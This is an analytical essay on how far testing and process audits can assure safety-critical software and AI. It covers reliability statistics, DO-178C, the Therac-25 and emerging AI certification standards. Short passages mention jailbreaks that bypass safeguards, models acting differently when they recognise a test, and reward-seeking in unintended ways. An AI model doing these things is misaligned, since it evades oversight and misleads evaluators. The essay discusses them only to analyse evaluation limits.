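Software has only design faults. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program doesn't wear out, so in one sense it is simply correct or incorrect. It still makes sense to speak of its failure rate, because the world supplies its inputs more or less at random, and it fails when an input reaches a fault. If the chance of failure is p for each input, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

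1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This rate describes the program in a particular setting. The same program can be very reliable for one user and unreliable for another who gives it different inputs.

The billion-hour requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, explicitly excluded software faults. Largely for arithmetical reasons, aviation authorities assess software mainly by how its developers worked, under a standard now called DO-178C.

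### How long a test has to run

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a system with that rate would have survived it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T.

A system that has run for 300 hours without failing has a failure rate of at most about 1 in 100 per hour, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour at the same confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. At 99% confidence it takes 4.6 billion hours. If the system fails once during the test, reaching 95% confidence takes about 4.7 billion hours.

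The lower targets are also hard to demonstrate by testing. According to the tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), demonstrating even the loosest SIL 1 requirement, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years for one unit. SIL 4 requires at least 300 million hours.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to be practical. In a slightly different calculation, Butler and Finelli worked out how long a tester would wait on average for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

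Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one reanalysed experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the most troublesome bugs first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

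Could other evidence fill the gap? Littlewood and Strigini went through the candidates:

- *Several versions by different teams.* Experiments showed that the versions fail together more often than independent ones would, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.
- *A good record.* If a development method has succeeded 10 times out of 10, and nobody had an opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is 11/12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target.
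- *Mathematical proof.* A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining these gives more confidence than any one alone, but they judged it orders of magnitude too little for the strictest requirements. They took a Bayesian approach, in which the tester starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. A tester who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for a year without failing should give it an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be much more confident, the tester must have had good reasons before the test began.

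Regulators have approved such systems anyway. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, although *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics admitting that it could not fully verify the software.

Computers have since become much cheaper, which makes very long simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and found that it still held. With enough simulated hours, the main doubts become whether the simulator is faithful and whether the checking program can recognise a wrong answer. The pair were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what using the methods recommended for a system's SIL proves about that system. The standard recommends development methods for each level but, as Ladkin and Littlewood note, doesn't require anyone to show that the software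 meets the corresponding failure rate.

Software reliability can still be measured in some cases. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Whether testing is practical depends largely on the target. If an emergency shutdown system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that it meets this target.

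### Three million trials of an AI model

For a model that answers separate requests, the tester counts trials instead of hours. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials, setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million failure-free trials.

That is quite feasible, and much easier than flying aircraft for 3 billion hours, because many copies of a model can answer at once. Checking the answers is harder. A person who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automated checker is faster, but the test then gives no information about the kinds of failure the checker can't detect.

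A failure rate of one in a million is also a loose target for a popular product. A model that met it while handling a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. Reducing that to one failure a day would require a rate of one in a billion, which would take 3 billion trials to show.

The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the model stays the same, the tester notices every failure, and the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. A million rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a million. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks the assumptions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution must be identical to the tested one, and that "very similar" isn't enough. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches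 on a hidden maintenance mode. The maintainers' operating records contain no example of this. A new user whose inputs differ only in including that combination will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect.

A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets an AI model to ignore its safeguards, works in much the same way, except that people search for it deliberately. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model explain how to build a weapon. A test of 3 million random prompts would have a 99.7% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and publish it, and the failure rate for anyone who copies it is close to 100%. The tester's estimate may be right for ordinary users, but it doesn't measure the risk from attackers.

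Honest use also changes as customers find new tasks for a model and developers connect it to new tools. Even experts can be wrong about what a system depends on. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, a developer assured assessors that its software did not use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The calculation is therefore most useful for accidental errors by a fixed model in a stable job, such as reading invoices, and least useful for deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model, one of the main worries about frontier AI.

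### Proposals for numerical limits on AI

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs the certificate covers, ε. A developer or auditor then estimates the model's failure rate by sampling, which requires no access to its internals. The model passes only if an upper bound on that rate is no higher than δ.

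To test an image classifier, the sampling method (called RoMA) makes many slightly altered versions of one image. For each version, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the tester can estimate from the curve's tail how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random set of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

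Levy and Perl report that on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with about 300 neurons, the method came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, and in those cases the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close. One was 94.44%, when the true value was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times larger than aviation's target failure rate of one in a billion, so this accuracy is no evidence that the method works for rates that low.

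Their main illustration is a car's automatic braking system, for which they adopt δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. It is a proof of concept without a measured failure rate. They get the margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. To bring that margin down to δ at 99% confidence, the number of images must be about

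n = ln(100) / (2δ²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

That is about 500 million times the 4.6 billion failure-free trials that simple counting would need. The method looks much more practical for a target such as one in a hundred, where the same formula gives about 23,000 images.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε. Their more useful contribution may be the first stage, which requires an authority, before anyone measures the system, to state publicly what failure rate it will accept. They compare this to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility.

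Other industries already have ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which Behrens and Özcan wrote for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In the other four industries, according to Özcan's summary, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies must show that their products are safe enough, and outside bodies inspect them repeatedly. AI companies mostly governed themselves. The think tank's *AI risk thresholds* urged governments to start work on international limits at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with AI companies there, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. More than a year later, Levy and Perl found that no major regulatory framework for AI put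 a number on acceptable risk.

The comparison shows that numerical limits are normal in dangerous industries, which is some reason to want them for AI, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could apply them yet. Aviation regulators had an accident record for choosing a target and part failure rates for calculating whether a design met it. Neither exists for AI catastrophes. If a society decided to tolerate one such catastrophe in 10,000 years, it would have to observe 30,000 years without one to confirm that the limit was being met.

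The alternative is to estimate the parts of the risk separately and multiply them, such as the chance that somebody attempts an attack, that the model helps, that the help makes the difference, and that other defences fail. Testing the model mainly helps to estimate the chance that it helps an attacker. If each of the four estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

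Littlewood and Strigini report that some safety engineers they respect object to demands for such probabilities, which these engineers think waste resources and tempt people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that choosing between two safety practices already involves judging which will lead to fewer accidents. Their reply seems right, but it is a much stronger argument for stating a rough estimate with its uncertainty than for setting a pass mark that depends on the estimate.

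### What capability thresholds do instead

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold defines what a model must not be able to do, at least without further safeguards, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended networks on its own. Koessler et al. consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

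The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has set a precedent for this kind of substitution. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts some cabin safety equipment used in evacuations from the usual probability requirement. Evacuations vary so much that the agency could not define suitable scenarios for calculating the probability, so it accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

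At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI developers promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, these and similar thresholds are supposed to mark the measurable point where a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. A developer can test for that point before anyone has been hurt and without knowing how many criminals will attempt it.

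A successful attack in a test shows that the model has the capability, but if testers don't produce one, they may just not have tried hard enough. Tech Policy Press cites a study in which a team of AI agents scored 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of finding security weaknesses. A developer that had tested only single agents could have wrongly concluded that its system was below the threshold. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the developer also has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, without a tolerable failure rate to compare them with.

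## Evidence from the development process

Testing can't show that a program meets the strictest safety targets, so regulators also look at how it was developed. Auditors read the requirements, design reviews, test records and fault reports, and judge whether the development process would probably have caught a dangerous mistake. Aviation and medical-device regulators both ask for such evidence. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors contributed to fatal overdoses in the 1980s, had very little of it.

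### The Therac-25

AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. That beam could kill a patient if the target was not in the way. Earlier machines had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

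*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, in which massive overdoses killed or seriously injured patients. Operators sometimes made mistakes, but the paper attributes the overdoses mainly to software errors and AECL's poor software engineering.

One of these errors was discovered in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, which only a practised typist could do, part of the program did not register it. The screen then showed the right prescription, but the machine moved its parts into position for electrons while keeping the beam at X-ray strength. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends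 on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first.

AECL did almost all its testing on the assembled system, according to *Medical Radiation*, a case study in SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering. An AECL manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have shown only, at 95% confidence, that the machine failed less than about once in 900 hours. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

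AECL's technical managers did not believe that its machine could overdose anyone. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the company modified its machines without reproducing the fault. In December 1985, a patient treated with one of the modified machines in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her hip. Staff continued her treatment, and Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents had been explained.

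An auditor who had asked for the Therac-25 software's specification and test plan before the first accident would have found very little. That would have been a warning, though it would not have located the bug. The case is weaker evidence that a better development process would have saved the patients. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL managed the software and controlled its quality. The lack of hardware interlocks also mattered, since the older Therac-20 had the same typing bug but its hardware stopped the beam.

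### DO-178C

DO-178C, the current edition of the aircraft software standard that RTCA first issued in 1982, tells developers what they must be able to show about their work. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
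| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

In DO-178C, an objective is one thing the developer must demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The standard's software levels differ in how much evidence and scrutiny they require. They don't establish that level A software fails less often than level B software, and the standard does not require a measured failure rate.

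Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but they also differ in how many objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author must check it. About 30 objectives require independence at level A, and fewer than 10 do at level C. The checker may work for the same company.

Most of the objectives depend on traceability. Suppose an aircraft's spoilers, the wing panels that help it slow down, should extend after landing when the wheels on both sides are on the ground, or whenever the pilot pulls an override lever. The developers break this requirement into more detailed ones, such as how long a wheel sensor must register weight before the program treats the aircraft as landed. They link each detailed requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. An auditor can follow the links down to find requirements nobody implemented, or up from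 the code to find functions nobody requested.

The certification authority, or someone acting for it, usually audits the project at four stages. The reviewers first read the plans, before the developers have written much code. They return when a good part of the code is written, and again when a good part of the testing is complete. At the last audit, they check that the developers have dealt with earlier findings and that the records describe the version that will fly. Because the reviewers see the plans early, a developer can't easily invent an orderly process afterwards.

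### Four tests out of eight

The strictest coverage rule in the table is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. In the spoiler example, let A mean that the left wheels are on the ground, B that the right wheels are, and C that the pilot has pulled the lever. The decision is then (A and B) or C. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

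| Test | A | B | C | Should the spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different results, so this pair isolates the effect of A. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

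At level B, the tests only have to produce each outcome once. Test 1 and a test with all three conditions false would meet that requirement. If a programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", so that one set of wheels was enough to extend the spoilers, both tests would still pass, but test 2 would fail and reveal the mistake.

MC/DC doesn't catch every bug, though. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote A and (B or C), so the lever works only if the left wheels are down. All four tests in the table still give the right answer. A tester who had isolated C by pairing test 2 with "no, yes, yes" would have found the bug, but both sets of tests satisfy the coverage rule.

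DO-178C requires developers to derive their tests from the requirements, and only then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, the developers may have missed a test or a requirement, or may have written code that no requirement calls for. But if a requirement is wrong, the code can still meet it and pass every test.

### Hazards and design history

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a structured way to look for possible failures before testing starts. For each part or function, a team lists how it could fail, what the effects would be and what would prevent or reveal the failure. Many teams then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

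Multiplying the scores can rank a minor fault above a more dangerous one. Take an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. A tenfold overdose might score 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for detection, which makes 100. A battery display that is often slightly wrong might score 3, 8 and 5, which makes 120. A team that went strictly by these numbers would fix the display first. FMEA also normally considers one failure at a time, so it can miss accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly, as in Tyler.

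*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), describes how American law requires medical-device manufacturers to document what a device must do, the resulting design, and each review, test and later change. These records form a design history file, which includes a hazard analysis that the manufacturer must update when new risks appear. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration replaced the underlying regulation with one based on an international standard. The standard uses a different name for the file, but manufacturers must still keep such records.

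The amount of control depends on the intended use. Among medical devices, a tongue depressor is in the lowest class and a deep brain implant is in the highest. Raji and colleagues observe that the same image-recognition algorithm could detect cats or tumours, with very different risks. Developers of general-purpose models have trouble classifying their models this way because their customers choose most of the uses.

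### An internal audit built from borrowed documents

Raji and colleagues, eight of whom worked at Google, combined these methods in a procedure for auditing an AI product before launch. They named it SMACTR after its five stages. The auditors work for the company and judge the product against the company's own ethical principles.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | Source of the idea |
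|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the product's purpose and whom it could affect | Ethical review | Review boards in biomedical research |
| | | Social impact assessment | Assessment of new developments and policies |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and begin the hazard analysis | Interview records | Audits in finance and healthcare |
| | | FMEA | Aerospace and other safety engineering |
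| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | Design checklist | Aerospace |
| | | Datasheet for the training data | Electronics |
| | | Model card | Machine-learning research |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that the FMEA identified, and rank the risks | Adversarial test results | Computer security |
| | | Chart of likelihood and severity | Safety engineering |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes | Updated FMEA and mitigation plan | Safety engineering |
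| | | Algorithmic design history file, which is the basis of the audit report | Medical devices |

A datasheet describes how people collected a dataset and what it is suitable for. A model card describes how developers built a model, its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people.

An imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles illustrates the stages. At the scoping stage, the worst likely harm is that the booth annoys or excludes some customers. In the mapping stage, the FMEA identifies customers who might be affected, such as people with autism and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. During artifact collection, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger. The auditors then test the model with pictures chosen to cause errors and find that it works less well for some under-represented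 groups. In the reflection stage, the company might retrain the model on more varied faces and turn the smile trigger off unless a customer asks for it.

The second hypothetical product is a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Here the auditors might recommend stopping the project. An outside auditor who arrived after launch could not have prevented the first injuries. In 2020, that auditor would probably also have had access only to the model's outputs.

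Both examples are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but do not show that it works. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that employees share the company's interests. They also do not specify how close the error rates for different groups must be for a product to pass.

When records are missing, SMACTR allows auditors to write them later or have the product team do so. A late record may describe the system accurately, but it is poor evidence that anyone thought about a risk when there was still time to change the design. The aviation reviewers visit at the planning stage partly to avoid this problem.

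### The missing specification

The strongest reason to doubt that aviation's methods will transfer to AI is that they depend on a detailed specification. DO-178C assumes that someone can describe the software's behavior precisely enough for a programmer to implement it. Engineers often use machine learning because no one can write such a description. For example, no one knows how to write rules that find a runway in fog from pixel brightness, so engineers label thousands of pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels.

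According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a team developing a neural network can produce only part of the usual evidence. It can still set requirements for the whole network, such as the share of runways it must find, but it can't link a requirement to particular weights, because people can't interpret them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all of which would have to satisfy an auditor.

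Tracing from the implementation back to the requirements also fails for trained networks. An auditor can find a hidden maintenance mode in ordinary code by looking for lines that no requirement explains. But an unwanted behaviour in a trained network can depend on the same weights as the wanted ones, which leaves no separate part for the auditor to find.

Coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. A network's program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, and each neuron takes part to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A test using one picture of a runway on a clear day would meet the coverage requirement without showing how the network performs in fog.

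The effects of a change are also harder to contain in machine learning than in conventional software. After altering one function of a conventional program, engineers can work out which others it affects and test those again. Raji and colleagues cite a description of machine learning in which changing anything changes everything, because training mixes all the data together. This also weakens failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which relies on dividing a system into parts whose failures can be understood separately.

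For a chatbot, even the top-level requirement is vague. "Be helpful and don't assist criminals" can't be tested the way "open the valve within 2 seconds" can. A developer could write something more exact, but *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), warns that the specifications a vendor chooses may not be sufficient for the problem. Some tasks may have no valid specification. The paper's examples include software that claims to infer criminality from a person's face, which would not work even if the company documented every step of building it.

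The argument has limits. Sometimes a network replaces a program that already gives the right answers, so engineers can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. For example, Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. Even without a specification, an auditor can still ask where the data came from, which version of the model the developers tested, who approved a change and what the developers knew at the time.

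### How aviation and carmakers have responded

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has tried to fill the gap with an approach it calls learning assurance. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process well enough for the model to perform as required, including on inputs it has not seen before. This moves traceability from the code to the data and training. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers set quality requirements for the datasets, check the data against them and record how each version of the model was produced, starting from the raw data. They test the model on separate data and must set a numerical limit on how much worse it could perform on new inputs. They must also show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware doesn't degrade it.

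The FAA has worked case by case. Collins's altitude adviser was a deliberately easy first trial, at level D, because the pilot always makes the decision. The company submitted a description of the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and procedure, and the test results. It then agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

The formal standards were at different stages in late 2026:

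| Document | Status | Models it admits |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed; comments closed in March, replies pending in September | Data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, that assists or cooperates with people |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August | Also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention |
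| ED-324 / ARP6983, the joint aviation standard | Draft in late October, due on 31 December | Supervised learning only, in models that don't change during use, up to level C |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | AI in production vehicles, without restriction to one learning method |

EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe a learned behaviour. It published its rule proposal on 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, but had not published it by September, according to AVweb's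 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The newest concept paper, released in June (EASA, 2026), discusses models beyond those in the first proposal, but it is guidance and doesn't approve any of them.

The joint standard comes from SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. Their committee has worked on the subject since 2019. The organizations' 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, reported about 1,800 comments in the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* later moved the target to the end of that year and scheduled a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for June 2027.

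ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs. It covers requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release, and works alongside the existing standards for vehicle safety. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes the specification's focus as safety over the entire life cycle of AI development and deployment. Its broader scope does not mean that carmakers have solved the problems that hold aviation back, because a specification can admit a type of model by requiring the developer to argue for it, without settling what argument is good enough.

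Aviation's preference for supervised learning makes sense given the missing specification. Each labelled picture specifies the right answer for one input. An auditor can check whether the labels are correct and whether the pictures leave out conditions such as snow or darkness. In reinforcement learning, the developer specifies only what earns a reward, and the model may earn it in a way that nobody intended.

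The restrictions also show that aviation has limited confidence in this evidence. EASA's initial policy accepts no machine learning in components at level A or B, and a developer can't get a lower level just by placing the network inside a larger system. The joint committee sets the same limit and describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance and acceptable error, which brings back the problem of measuring very low failure rates. The problem is less severe at level C, where a failure should not bring down the aircraft.

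Frontier models fall well outside the joint standard because developers train them on huge collections of mostly unlabelled text, then use reinforcement learning, and update them often. A ban on model changes during use would be easy to apply to a frozen version, but very little else in the aviation drafts would help a general-purpose model gain approval.

### Does a careful process make a safe product?

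Critics of process audits object that compliance proves only that the developers were diligent, and diligent developers can still build the wrong thing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their flight-control software acted on false sensor data largely as its requirements specified. Records can also hide problems that people would rather not discuss. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research showing that critical safety problems persisted behind formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

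The usual reply is that aviation's process seems to work. Levy and Perl write that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is impressive if true, but they support it with a single citation, and the claim depends heavily on how investigators attribute crashes. They could classify the 737 MAX crashes as failures of requirements, sensors or training instead of software. Counting only crashes also leaves out accidents such as one in 2008, when a Qantas Airbus A330's certified flight-control software mishandled false data and pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people.

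Even a billion flight hours without a software-caused crash would show only, at 95% confidence, that such crashes happen fewer than three times per billion hours across the fleet. That is a very good result, but it averages over many different programs and doesn't confirm the billion-hour target for each critical failure. There is no comparison group of airliners with uncertified software. Backup systems and trained pilots also help keep software faults from causing crashes, and accident investigators help stop faults from recurring.

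Aviation's record is therefore decent evidence that the industry as a whole controls the risks of conventional software, but weaker evidence about how much the development audits contribute. It provides almost no evidence about learned weights, because aviation has so little experience with them.

Evidence of diligence can still help a developer, particularly in court. Courts decide negligence claims by asking whether a company took reasonable care, and Kierans and colleagues point out that following common practice may not be enough. In a 1932 case, an American court found a tugboat unfit because it lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues propose the documentation and third-party validation required by DO-178C, an aviation software standard, as a model for frontier AI. They argue that good records would reduce liability for responsible developers,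 and that these requirements have helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable.

That incentive may work less well for a developer with something to hide, which may prefer to write down as little as possible because a court could later read it. AECL's thin records left outsiders with only partial information about its development process, even after the deaths. An auditor who visits during training can see that a hazard analysis is missing or that it leaves out the model itself, and can object before release. This part of the aviation system needs a developer that lets the auditor in early and a rule that work can't continue until somebody has answered the objection, but it doesn't need a line-by-line specification.

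## Security evaluation: assurance levels, access and adversarial testing

Auditors of aircraft software mostly look for honest mistakes, but computer security evaluators have to assume that an intelligent attacker is looking for the same mistakes. Governments have organised security evaluations on that assumption since the 1980s. AI auditors can learn a good deal from them, though much of it is discouraging.

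### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department wanted a single computer to hold both secret and unclassified files without leaking one into the other. In August 1983 its National Computer Security Center published criteria for such systems, which everybody called the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, tells the story as someone who had reviewed the drafts. Vendors submitted products, and the centre's evaluators assigned each one a class:

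| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (minimal protection) | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system logs what each user does and clears old data from storage before reusing it | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry security labels that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | The design is well structured, and the developer has searched for hidden leaks | 6 |
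| B3 | The security functions sit in a core small enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | The developer has mathematically verified the design | 4 |

The step from C2 to B1 mattered most to the military. Suppose an analyst with access to secret files runs a game from a colleague, and the game contains a hidden instruction to copy her files into an unclassified folder. A C2 system allows the copy because the game runs with her permissions, but a B1 system blocks it because the label "secret" restricts where any program can write the data.

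The centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move quickly to higher levels. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 evaluations in 15 years, only four of them at A1. These evaluations covered fewer than 76 different products because some vendors submitted several versions.

Evaluations were slow partly because evaluators and vendors disagreed about what the criteria meant. The Orange Book required access controls on "named objects", such as files, but it was unclear whether these included a channel through which two programs exchange messages. An early draft had listed real systems as examples of each class, but the centre removed them before publication, so evaluators had nothing concrete to compare a product with. The draft had listed IBM's RACF as an example of C2, but RACF then received only C1, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused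 storage. A 1988 entry in an online forum on the criteria defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

Documentation caused further delay. The Orange Book required little of it at C2 and B1, but evaluators insisted that they could not understand a product without detailed design documents. Vendors hired contractors to write these solely for the evaluators, and the programmers did not use them.

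The top classes were also technically difficult to meet. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) notes that it is impossible in practice to eliminate covert channels, which are ways of passing information that nobody designed for the purpose. For example, a program that handles secrets could keep the disk busy to signal a one and leave it idle to signal a zero, while a program without clearance measures how fast the disk responds. Lipner puts more weight on weak demand. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 because the market was too small. Commercial customers had no use for security labels, and a naval experiment found that an email system built around them was almost unusable.

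The government then lowered its ambitions. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose from two in 1987 to a peak of 17 in 1994. Most large vendors built the C2 features into their operating systems, and those features are common today. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

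A C2 rating could still mislead a buyer. Schneier on Security's *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001) reports that the rating for Windows NT applied only to a specific configuration. The first NT machines to earn it had no network connection, but most customers used NT on a network.

### The seven levels of the Common Criteria

Only American vendors could enter the Orange Book programme, so other countries set up their own. A vendor with customers on both sides of the Atlantic therefore needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its main European rival. By 2015, according to Lipner, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the new scheme and nine more accepted the results.

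The Orange Book had combined security features with scrutiny, so a vendor that wanted more scrutiny had to add more features. The Common Criteria separated them. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects, against which threats and in what surroundings. The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, then determines how hard the evaluator has to check those claims. In version 3.1, which laboratories used for many years, the levels worked roughly like this:

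| Level | Evidence added | Evaluator's work | Attacker the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Description of the interfaces; user guidance | Run some independent tests; search public sources for known weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design; developer's test results | Repeat a sample of the developer's tests; analyse the design for weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller design; security measures at the development site | Also check the site and how thoroughly the developer tested | Basic |
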